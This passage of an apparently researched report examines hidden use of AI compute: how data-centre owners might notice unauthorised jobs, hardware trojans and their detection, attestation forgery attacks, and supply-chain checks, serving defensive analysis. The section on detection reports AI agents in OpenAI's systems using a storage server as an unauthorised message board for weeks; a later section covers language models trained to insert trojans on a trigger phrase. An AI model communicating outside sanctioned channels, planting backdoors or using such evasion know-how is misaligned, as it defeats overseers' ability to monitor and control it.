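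The network evidence is weaker than claimed, at least at the edge of the building. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which take up about 59 terabytes at four bytes each. Bringing that in over eight months would need an average of only 24 megabits a second, less than many home internet connections provide. At the same speed, a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in about four days. The heavy traffic in a training run is between the servers, and only someone watching the internal network would see it.

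| Trace | Who usually has the record | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU use | Tenant or operator, through monitoring software | Running a different operating system that the monitoring does not cover |
| Power draw of each server | Operator, through the BMC | False readings from a compromised BMC |
| Electricity used by a rack or hall | Landlord or operator, through separate meters | A job too small to stand out |
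| Traffic between servers | Operator, through its network switches | A job that fits in one server |
| Traffic leaving the building | Operator or network company | Slow transfers, or drives carried by hand |

These records help only if someone compares them. The provider that exposed its monitoring data was already recording every tenant's GPU use, and Nanos and colleagues noticed that many of the GPUs were idle. An intruder using a tenant's idle chips might go unnoticed for some time, because the provider would see a busy server with a paying customer, which is normal, and the customer might not be looking. Large AI developers often restrict what their provider can see on the servers they rent, so the provider could not easily check on their behalf.

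Broken servers could also provide cover. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in very large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so some machines are always expected to be unavailable. A server recorded as broken but drawing full power would be suspicious, but repair records and power readings may be in different systems.

Smaller thefts are much harder to notice. One eight-GPU server is less than a tenth of a percent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. Running all year, it would provide about 70,000 chip-hours, which could be enough to adapt an existing model or run one for a small group. A training run as large as DeepSeek's would take forty such thefts, and the servers would be poorly connected to each other. Running copies of a finished model is easier to spread across servers, because each can work independently.

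Real incidents suggest that detection can be slow. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into servers running Ray, a program that distributes AI work across machines, for about seven months. Some of them used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's research systems used a software storage server as an unauthorised message board from mid-May 2026 until early July, when they overloaded it. OpenAI had given the agents their computing power, so this was not theft, but the company took about seven weeks to notice the activity on its own machines.

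Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how long the owner of a working data centre takes to notice a large hidden AI job. The argument that the owner would notice therefore rests on reasoning about power and money. It is convincing if an outsider takes hundreds of chips that the owner wants to rent out, but weak if someone takes only a few.

A dishonest employee who controls the logs could delete the record of a job or mark the servers as under repair. The electricity would still pass through the landlord's or the utility's meter, which the employee probably cannot alter, so someone outside the company could find a mismatch with the logs. But if the company itself is selling computing power to an unauthorised user, there may be no mismatch, because the chips are busy, the electricity bill is normal and a customer is paying. Power and network records can show that the chips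 are working, but not who benefits from the work.

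## Laboratory tests of hidden circuits and their detection

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Unlike firmware, which an investigator can copy from a server and read, a trojan can be found only by examining the circuits or happening to trigger it. Nobody has publicly confirmed one in a working AI server, so almost everything known about them comes from laboratories. Researchers have built trojans that are tiny and powerful, and a blind trial on real chips found 37 of 40 small changes. But AI chips are far larger than the chips in that trial, and the detection method requires a design file that tenants don't have.

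### Triggers, payloads and points of entry

Most hardware trojans have two parts, a payload and a trigger. The payload does the harm, for example by giving a program administrator rights. The trigger keeps the payload inactive until a rare event occurs, so that the chip behaves normally during testing. Some trojans have no trigger and work all the time. According to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), a more elaborate trigger is less likely to go off by accident, but it needs more circuitry, which is easier to see or measure.

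A trojan can enter at the design stage through a dishonest employee, compromised design software or a ready-made circuit block from another company. The designer then sends a layout file, which specifies every shape on the chip, to a factory. Nvidia, for example, designs its GPUs, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one factory employee with access to the files, or a hacker who intercepted them, could swap circuits without the rest of the factory knowing. During packaging and shipping, someone could replace a finished chip with an altered copy.

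How a trojan can be found depends largely on when it was inserted. Comparing a chip with its design can reveal changes made in the factory or afterwards, but if the trojan was already in the design, the two will match.

### A backdoor in 1,341 gates

The first landmark demonstration is also the closest to a backdoor that would provide computing power. In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, King, Tucek and colleagues (2008) added 1,341 logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation) to an open-source processor with about 1.79 million, an increase of less than 0.08 percent. They ran the modified processor on a programmable chip, with a full Linux operating system, rather than manufacturing it.

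A network packet triggered the backdoor. The operating system inspected and discarded the packet, but by then the processor had loaded hidden instructions from it. The attacker could then log in to any account with a preset password. The attack slowed other programs by an average of 1.34 percent, compared with 1.32 percent when an intruder did the same things using the real password. Keeping the backdoor permanently open slowed them by 13 percent, which an administrator might notice.

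In an AI server, this trojan would fit more naturally in the host processor or a network card than in a GPU, because GPUs get their work from the host. The packet would still have to get through the data centre's firewalls, and the intruder would then have to hide any large job from the owner.

### A trojan with no added parts

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed the dopants, the impurities that manufacturers put into silicon to control how transistors conduct, without adding any gates or wires. The wrong dopant can permanently fix a transistor's output while leaving every visible layer of the chip unchanged.

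Researchers applied a trojan, a hidden malicious change to a circuit, to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, though not to an Intel chip. The generator normally produces numbers with 128 unpredictable bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The trojan reduced this to 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The output still passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, and the altered design passed its built-in self-test. An outsider who knew about the trojan could guess encryption keys made with the generator. That could help them get into a server, but the trojan would not give them computing power by itself.

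*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could distinguish altered dopants. A year earlier, Becker and colleagues had expected microscopes to miss them. The inspector has to expose a deeper layer of the chip and take up to 16 times as many images as for a metal layer, so finding such a trojan is laborious.

### A2, an analog trigger

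Yang and colleagues had a processor containing their trojan, A2, manufactured with 65-nanometre technology. (Chip generations are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean smaller features.) A2's trigger is a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a certain rarely used wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away, but a program that switches the wire over and over fills the capacitor. The trojan then gives that program full control of the processor.

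The A2 trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 1/160,000 of the chip's area. It worked in all ten chips the researchers tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five ordinary programs set it off. An equivalent trigger built from normal digital circuits needed 91 cells, the standard building blocks of a chip, while A2's trigger took up about as much space as one or two cells.

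To use A2, an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. The attack would suit a customer who shares a server and wants to escape from their part of it. A bare-metal tenant would gain much less because they already control the operating system.

### Why routine tests miss small trojans

Manufacturers test every chip by feeding it inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. These tests are good at finding manufacturing defects, which aren't designed to evade them. But King and colleagues calculate that even a modest processor has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible states, so no test can try more than a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker can choose a hidden circuit's trigger from the rest.

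Another method compares a suspect chip's power use with that of a "golden chip" known to be clean. In the longer version of their paper, Becker and colleagues (2014) write that such comparisons typically miss trojans that are more than a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the chip. A2's trigger drew an estimated half a microwatt at most, less than a thirty-thousandth of the power the processor used when running programs. Finding a golden chip is also a problem, because the usual way to show that a batch is clean is to photograph some of its chips layer by layer, which destroys them.

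### The blind trial of 2023

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well such photographs reveal small changes. They used four chips from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations, together with the original design files. They assumed that the design was clean and that any tampering happened in the factory or in transit.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes a test of whether changes to a chip can be found by comparing it with its design files. Circuits cannot be added to a finished chip, so one researcher altered the design files instead, which creates the same mismatch. He made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four imitated a logic cell added where the design had only filler, and six imitated a cell replaced by a different one. The searchers, who did not know what he had changed or where, ground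 and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

In all, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed from the design files, and the searchers found 37. They found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

The software also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on the 28-nanometre chip. That is a small share of the cells, but only one in fifteen flagged cells was a real change, and on the 28-nanometre chip only 7 out of 367 were. A person could check that many images in a day or two. Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the software needed at most another five.

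This is good evidence that the method works on small chips from older generations, but weaker evidence of how well it works at 28 nanometres. That chip had only six replaced cells, and finding three of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 12 to 88 percent.

The result also casts some doubt on how well A2 would stay hidden. A searcher with the design file can find a malicious gate by noticing a gate where the design has filler, and the searchers did this every time. Yang and colleagues thought that visual inspection had little hope of finding A2, because one malicious gate looks much like the thousands around it. The trial did not include A2 itself, however.

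### Cells that look identical

Puschner and colleagues hoped that sharper images or better software would find the changes they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried better software on the same images. Their software compares the positions of the metal contacts in each cell with the average positions in up to 50 cells of the same type. It found all 24 replaced cells.

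| Generation | Cells examined | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The table counts false alarms only for replaced cells. The new software did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because it mistook bright specks in the images for contacts. Its perfect detection rate is less impressive than it would have been in the original trial, because the answers were public by the time the software was tested.

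More worryingly, some cell types of equal width do different things but have identical contact patterns. Dorschel and colleagues compared all the cell types of equal width and found five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one each at 90 and 40, and none at 65. Most pairs are logical opposites, so swapping one cell for the other reverses the output. The 2023 trial made random changes that included none of these swaps, but a skilled attacker would choose them.

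The researchers designed a version of a small open-source processor at 28 nanometres to show what an attacker could do with two such swaps. Every program on it would run with full privileges. They did not manufacture it, but the images of those cells suggest that an inspector would see nothing wrong. This trojan has no trigger, so a tester would detect it as soon as they tried a forbidden operation and the processor allowed it. Adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

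Designers can prevent this by leaving out the nine cell types in those five pairs. Doing so in the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013 percent and had a similarly small effect on speed and power use. An attacker could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer resemble any legitimate cell in the design. The designer has to make this change before manufacture, and a buyer cannot add it later.

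Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. They base this on four chips, only one of which stood out, and the study includes only one cell library per generation.

### Language models and trojans in the design

Imaging can't find a trojan that was already in the design, so other researchers look for suspicious patterns in the design. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model to convert design code into numerical summaries. From these, a second program predicts whether a block contains a trojan, what type it is and which lines it is on. Its developers built a collection of more than 17,000 designs covering four families of trojan. *SALTY* (2025) uses a neural network to analyse how a circuit's parts connect, and needs no golden chip. Its developers report that it also works on circuits unlike those it was trained on, which matters because a real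 attacker would probably not use a trojan from a public collection.

Language models also help attackers. *TrojanGYM* (2026) uses them to insert trojans into design code and adapt the trojans to what a detector catches. *CITADEL* (2026) guides the insertion with a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses. If an attacker can run the defender's detector, passing it is weak evidence that a design is free of trojans.

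Engineers also use language models to write design code, and someone could train such a model to insert a trojan only when the request contains a certain phrase. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence that operates while the model is writing, but it does not cover cases where the phrase is part of the functional requirements, which it leaves for future work.

A chip's layout may have room for a trojan even when its design is clean. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to make 7-nanometre chip layouts resistant to tampering, while three experts attacked them. Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. Of these experiments, this one used the manufacturing generation closest to that of current AI chips, but it tested layouts on a computer rather than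 finished chips.

### Trojans in AI accelerators

The trojans researchers have designed for AI accelerators so far mostly produce wrong answers. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes one that swaps a model's scores for two categories, either at regular intervals or permanently after a set number of results, so a model that sorts images would confuse two kinds of object. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes tampering that makes the arithmetic units wear out early, which is meant to pass the factory's tests and cause errors later.

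Both would harm the chip's legitimate user without letting an outsider run jobs. Someone who wants free computing power also has a reason to avoid this kind of trojan, since they need the chips to work properly.

### What applies to a current AI chip

The demonstrations of attacks probably carry over to AI chips better than the methods of detection do, because a larger chip has more places to hide a given circuit. At roughly four transistors per gate, the 1,341 gates King and colleagues used would make up about one part in 15 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, far too small a share for a comparison of power use to reveal. But an attacker in the factory has to work out what the circuits do before altering them, and this gets harder as chips grow. Becker and colleagues thought that this, together with learning how the manufacturer tests its chips, would probably be the main obstacle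 in practice.

Large chips are hard to image. The 28-nanometre area in the 2023 trial was just under one square millimetre and took 36 hours to photograph. An H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need about three and a half years. Its features are also smaller and would need sharper images. Several faster microscopes could share the work, but a larger chip would also produce more false alarms. At the 2023 rate for 28 nanometres, there would be about 245,000 false alarms per billion cells, and an H100 probably has billions of cells. An inspector could instead photograph only the most sensitive parts of the chip, such as the circuits that control privileges, and accept the risk of missing something elsewhere.

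An AI chip package also contains many pieces of silicon, more than a hundred in the Nvidia B300. The B300 has two large processor chips and eight stacks of memory, each with twelve memory chips on top of a control chip, so most of the pieces are underneath others. Photographing only the processors would miss the control chips, which handle all the data going in and out of memory. Some newer manufacturing processes also put power wiring on the back of the chip, which would cover the side that Puschner and colleagues photographed.

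Inspection at this level of detail destroys the chip. X-ray imaging can in principle avoid this, but Dorschel and colleagues explain that it either needs a particle accelerator or can't show fine enough detail. An owner can therefore only inspect some chips and draw conclusions about the rest. Sampling works best against tampering with the factory's masks, the templates for printing circuits, because every chip printed from an altered mask has the same trojan. It works badly against a single altered chip swapped in during shipping, because the inspector would have to pick that chip by chance.

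Getting the design file may be the largest obstacle for anyone who rents. Nvidia guards its layouts as trade secrets, so tenants, landlords and even the chips' owners can't repeat the 2023 trial on an H100. They could pay a laboratory to compare two H100s, which might expose a swapped chip but not a trojan present in both. Nvidia could let an outside laboratory compare chips bought on the open market with the design files and publish the results. Tenants would still have to trust that the files were clean and that the chips in their own servers were like the ones destroyed in testing.

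## Laboratory attacks on attestation

Looking for a hidden circuit destroys the chip, so a tenant who wants to know what it is renting has to rely mainly on attestation, the machine's signed report on itself. In 2025 and 2026, researchers forged these reports on current Intel servers, in one case with equipment that cost under $1,000, and made AI work on an unprotected machine appear protected. Most of the attacks require someone to open the server. Intel and AMD leave it to the company that houses the server to prevent that, and in a colocation hall that could be any of several companies.

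### How attestation works

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret number into each processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the steps in AMD's version of confidential computing, which protects a whole virtual machine from the company that runs the server. A small security processor on the same chip starts before the main cores and derives a signing key from the secret number and the chip's firmware versions. Each chip therefore has its own key, and a firmware update changes it.

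When a customer's virtual machine starts, the security processor measures what goes into its memory, one page at a time. It computes a hash, a short number that changes completely if even one byte of the data changes, and combines each page with the hash of everything before it:

new hash = H(previous hash, hash of this page, the page's address and type)

The final hash therefore depends on every page and the order they arrived in. It typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings, but not programs or files that the machine loads later.

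The virtual machine then requests a report of about one kilobyte, containing the final hash, the firmware versions and some security settings. The customer normally sends a fresh random number and checks that the report contains it, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The security processor signs the whole report.

The customer's software, called the verifier, checks the signature against AMD's certificates and makes sure AMD has not revoked them. It also compares the hash with one the customer calculated in advance from its own copy of the software. If every check passes, the customer sends the virtual machine the keys to its data or its AI model.

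Nvidia's GPUs produce their own reports in much the same way. The verifier sends a random number, the GPU signs its measurements, and the verifier compares them with reference values from Nvidia, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. The GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the Intel or AMD host processor, so Nvidia's attestation service checks the reports from both chips, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up.

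On Nvidia's current Blackwell systems, encryption covers the links between up to eight GPUs. In the company's tests on a B300 system, turning on confidential computing slowed a large language model by 1 to 7.5 percent, so speed is now a weak reason to leave it off.

### What a valid report proves

If nobody has broken the chip or stolen its key, a valid report proves that a genuine chip with known firmware started a known piece of software. As Asad and colleagues point out, a program with a backdoor also gets a valid report, so the verifier has to know which hashes belong to trustworthy programs. The report also describes the virtual machine only at startup, so it does not reveal a break-in an hour later.

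An attestation report does not establish where the machine is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) stress this about Intel and AMD processors in *Proof of Cloud*, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same point about Nvidia's GPUs. An H100 in Virginia and a smuggled one in Shenzhen can produce equally valid reports. A report also does not show who has physical access to the server or who is paying for it. A company that secretly rents chips for an unauthorised user can run exactly the software its provider expects, and all its reports will be valid.

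Confidential computing can make an unauthorised user harder to notice. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a GPU in confidential mode blocks the baseboard management controller (BMC) from accessing tenant data and gives it only basic information about the card's health. This closes one way of spying on tenants, but it also removes some of the records an operator could use to spot a suspicious job, although the building's electricity use can still be measured.

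### Why repeated ciphertext leaks information

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the protected area where confidential computing takes place. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel offers SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD offers SEV-SNP.

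The protected area ends at the edge of the processor. The server's main memory is on separate modules, so the processor encrypts data before sending it there. Someone with physical access can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to record or alter the signals passing between them.

Intel and AMD servers encrypt this memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can see when a location returns to an earlier value. If a location only ever holds "yes" or "no", it will show only two ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper who learns which is which can read that location from then on.

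Repetition can reveal a secret key in the same way. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess, but signing software often processes the key in small pieces and looks up a stored value for each one. If each piece has four bits, there are only 16 stored values, and an eavesdropper who can tell which one the processor fetched learns four bits of the key. Identifying the value fetched for each of the 64 pieces reveals the whole key.

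Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same weakness on the link between the host and the GPU, and call it "unacceptable" for repeated messages to look the same. Nvidia avoids this on that link by mixing a changing number into each message, but Intel and AMD do not do so for main memory.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness to steal a key that underlies Intel's attestation reports. Their interposer only records traffic, and they built it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

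*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that an eavesdropper could learn which memory addresses a protected program used. But Chuang and colleagues put the cost of earlier equipment at about $170,000, and their own attack was the first of this kind on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

The researchers tested the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6, the family that includes the host processors in Nvidia's DGX B300.

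Intel's system relies on one component to certify the keys that sign a server's reports. The researchers extracted this component's key from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign any report on any computer, without a protected environment. A verifier would accept these reports because the key was genuine.

The researchers forged the host processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, without stealing a key from an Nvidia GPU. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. A customer relying on those checks would have sent private data or model weights to a machine whose operator could read them.

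The result for AMD was narrower. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer reads it directly from the wires. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract a signing key that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system.

A forged report can defeat a check on how people use computing power, though it does not give them any. If a government relied on attestation to confirm that chips were running only approved software, an operator with a stolen key could run other software and keep sending the expected reports. Governments that used attestation to verify a treaty would have the same problem.

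### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, from the same two American universities as TEE.fail, also recorded encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the attack's cost at under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes.

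Battering RAM tampers with memory traffic instead of only recording it. Its device behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). On AMD servers, it could make a tampered virtual machine pass attestation (Keysight, 2025). KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work, says the device cost less than 50 euros.

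*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) extended tampering to DDR5. The researchers' device makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Encryption does not reveal this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The memory lacks freshness protection, which would guarantee that the data is the latest version. The researchers used DDRop to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX.

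Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Reported cost | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Under €50 | Access to memory protected by SGX; tampered AMD virtual machines that pass attestation |
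| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports; unprotected GPU work that passes Nvidia's checks |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | "Low-cost" | Forged TDX reports; interference with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD |

Both DDR5 attacks require more than an interposer. DDRop also requires control of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), and the TEE.fail team modified the operating system.

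### Attacks without physical access

Some of the 2026 attacks use only software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with this secret can compute the chip's signing key for any firmware version, so a server with old, vulnerable firmware can pass for a fully updated one.

The attacker has to control the server and rewrite its stored firmware, which Shen and Qin did through the baseboard management controller. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. But that flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, so verifiers would probably be safest rejecting reports from Milan processors.

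*Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP, in which a malicious hypervisor can read and alter a protected virtual machine or forge valid attestation reports. The makers designed confidential computing to prevent this kind of attack, but not physical attacks.

An attacker may also be able to misuse a genuine attestation report without breaking the chip that produced it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but sends data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's system for processing private WhatsApp data with AI was among those affected.

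### What the makers exclude

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist. Intel (2025) declined to give WireTap and Battering RAM entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and pointed out that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail.

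Nvidia's position is less clear. In its white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones. One of their stated goals is to prevent interposers on memory or on the link to the GPU from leaking data. But they leave Intel and AMD to protect the host's memory, and both companies exclude interposers from the attacks they defend against. A customer who read only the white paper could reasonably expect protection against interposers on the host's memory, which none of the three companies provides.

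The exclusion makes some sense for a large cloud company that guards its own buildings. Such a company would risk its reputation by tampering with customers' servers, and there seem to be no public reports of these attacks outside a laboratory. Still, customers have to make an odd distinction. Asad and colleagues explain that, under this design, the cloud company is a possible enemy when it runs the software but is trusted when it houses the hardware.

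In colocation, the customer may not know whom it is trusting with the hardware, because its contract is with the chip owner and another company may guard the building. The landlord's technician can open a rack but usually cannot log in to the server, and a bare-metal tenant controls the software but cannot touch the machine. Either would therefore need an accomplice or a second weakness, such as a flaw in the BMC, to carry out TEE.fail or DDRop.

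The chip owner and any operator who maintains the servers often have both kinds of access already, so they could attack most easily. If they are secretly serving an unauthorised user, they also have a reason to forge evidence of compliance, and a threat model that trusts the physical host is weakest in this case.

### Stronger memory encryption

The most direct remedy is memory encryption that never produces the same ciphertext twice and detects when old data has been put back. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger protection but could encrypt only 512 megabytes, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Tracking the latest version of every piece of data takes extra space and time, and a DGX B300 has two terabytes of system memory. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in current processors through an update,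 so this remedy would require new ones.

Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors, which can help against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM. It does not stop eavesdropping, and it would probably not stop DDRop, because old data would still match the check code stored with it. AMD has added a check for redirected memory when the server starts, but Battering RAM only starts redirecting memory after that check.

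Nvidia's Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell, extend encryption across a whole rack, according to VentureBeat. But the interposer attacks targeted the host processor's memory, so encrypting more of the links between GPUs would not alone stop them.

### Binding a GPU's report to its host

The GPU report in the TEE.fail demonstration was genuine but came from another computer. Nvidia could prevent this by making a GPU's report valid only for the host that contains the GPU. Its current systems offer partial protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after the whole chain of reports passes, but two valid reports do not by themselves prove that both chips are in the same machine. A verifier that recorded each GPU's identity could at least detect when two servers present reports from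 the same GPU.

Binding would not help much against an operator who had stolen the host processor's key. The operator could install a real GPU, forge the host's report and still read the customer's data on the host. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about AI models through attestation, excludes both memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs from its threat model.

Outsiders also struggle to judge how well Nvidia's part of the system works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of that part, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

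### Tamper-evident enclosures

A sealed case would make it harder to install an interposer unnoticed. The security modules that banks use to store keys go further, and many erase the keys if someone opens the module. Google takes a similar approach with ordinary servers, using rack alarms and case sensors.

AI servers are difficult to keep sealed because they need frequent repairs. Each repair would break the seal, and someone the customer trusts would have to inspect the machine before resealing it. A seal also doesn't help if the interposer was already inside when the machine was sealed. Sealed enclosures therefore protect a chip owner from the landlord's technicians better than they protect a customer from the chip owner, unless an independent party controls the seals.

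### Tying a report to a known building

Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second signature that shows which company houses the server. It comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the main processor, and the data centre company issues the chip's certificate. The verifier then has one report that depends on Intel and another that depends on the data centre.

The two signatures must come from the same machine. Otherwise, an attacker could run the virtual machine at home and forward questions about its location to an honest server in the cloud. Both reports therefore include measurements of the same start-up software, which the verifier can compare. If a customer rents the whole physical server, the design also ties the TPM's signing key to the server's measured software and includes a hash of that key in the processor's report. The researchers built the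 system on Intel servers rented from Google. It does not work on AMD's processors because they do not yet record enough measurements after start-up.

This design relies on the data centre company not to tamper with its own hardware and to issue certificates honestly. That may be reasonable for Google. In colocation, the landlord knows the building but may not control the servers, and the chip owner who controls them may be the party the customer distrusts. A diverted server would also still contain its TPM. Rezabek and colleagues assume that someone clears the sensitive keys when a server leaves the protected site, but a smuggler has no reason to do so.

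A simpler option is to keep a list of processors in known, secure buildings and reject attestation reports from all others. Chuang and colleagues suggest this, and Intel says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. AMD's reports can also identify the chip, although cloud companies may choose a type of key that hides the chip's identity.

A list of servers and their locations would make a stolen key much less useful, because the key would have to come from a server on the list. Without one, an attacker can open a server anywhere in the world, steal its key and use it to forge reports for other machines. But the list shows only where each server was when someone last checked, so the servers would also have to be inspected repeatedly or their location tested separately, such as by measuring how long signals take to reach the chip.

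## Checking the supply chain: records, measurements and sampling

A list of trusted servers is useful only if the servers were sound when they were added. Some server makers now sign a record of each machine's parts, which lets a buyer detect a swapped component on delivery. Inspecting a few hundred servers out of 10,000 is enough to expose large-scale substitution. But a single carefully altered server would probably go undetected, and each later repair makes the factory's record less accurate.

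### From the factory to the rack

Suppose a company buys an eight-GPU server through a reseller and has a contractor install it in a colocation hall. Checks at each handover can reveal some changes to the server, but others are hard to detect.

| Handover | What someone can check | What is hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker to server maker | Serial and lot numbers, and the chip's own cryptographic identity | Circuits that differ from the design |
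| Server maker to reseller | A signed list of parts and firmware versions | A part that was already malicious when it reached the factory |
| Reseller to data centre | Seals and delivery records, then the parts and firmware against the signed list | An added device that does not identify itself |
| Contractor to operator | The server's identity, rack position and network connections | Tampering with cables or power equipment |
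| Technician to operator, after a repair | The new part's serial number and signature | Anything else the technician did inside the case |

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* that organisations typically accept a machine's history and condition without using any technology to confirm them. Their guide describes a demonstration that NIST ran with Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and other companies to show how a buyer could check both. It covers only what a customer can verify electronically, so it leaves out guards, seals on crates and background checks.

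It also doesn't cover most of the equipment in the building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on input from 21 security experts and warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed. Most such equipment has no security chip to prove its identity, so someone has to inspect it by eye.

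### Component lists

The simplest record is a list of what is in the machine. In Intel's system, a tool at the server maker's factory creates a file recording the components' part, batch, serial and lot numbers and their origins. The server maker sends the file to Intel, which signs it. After delivery, the buyer downloads the file and runs a program that scans the server and compares the results with the file. The scan covers parts including the motherboard, processor, memory modules, drives, power supplies and network devices.

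Lot numbers remain useful after delivery. If a supplier discovers a counterfeit batch a year later, the owner can look up which servers contain parts from it. Similarly, an owner with a list of each server's firmware could have found the servers affected by the American Megatrends BMC flaws without opening them.

The buyer has to trust both whoever compiled the list and the parts themselves, because most parts report their own serial numbers. A counterfeit with a copied number would match the list. An interposer like the one in the TEE.fail attack would probably not change the list either, because the genuine memory module would still be in place and reporting its serial number.

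### Platform certificates

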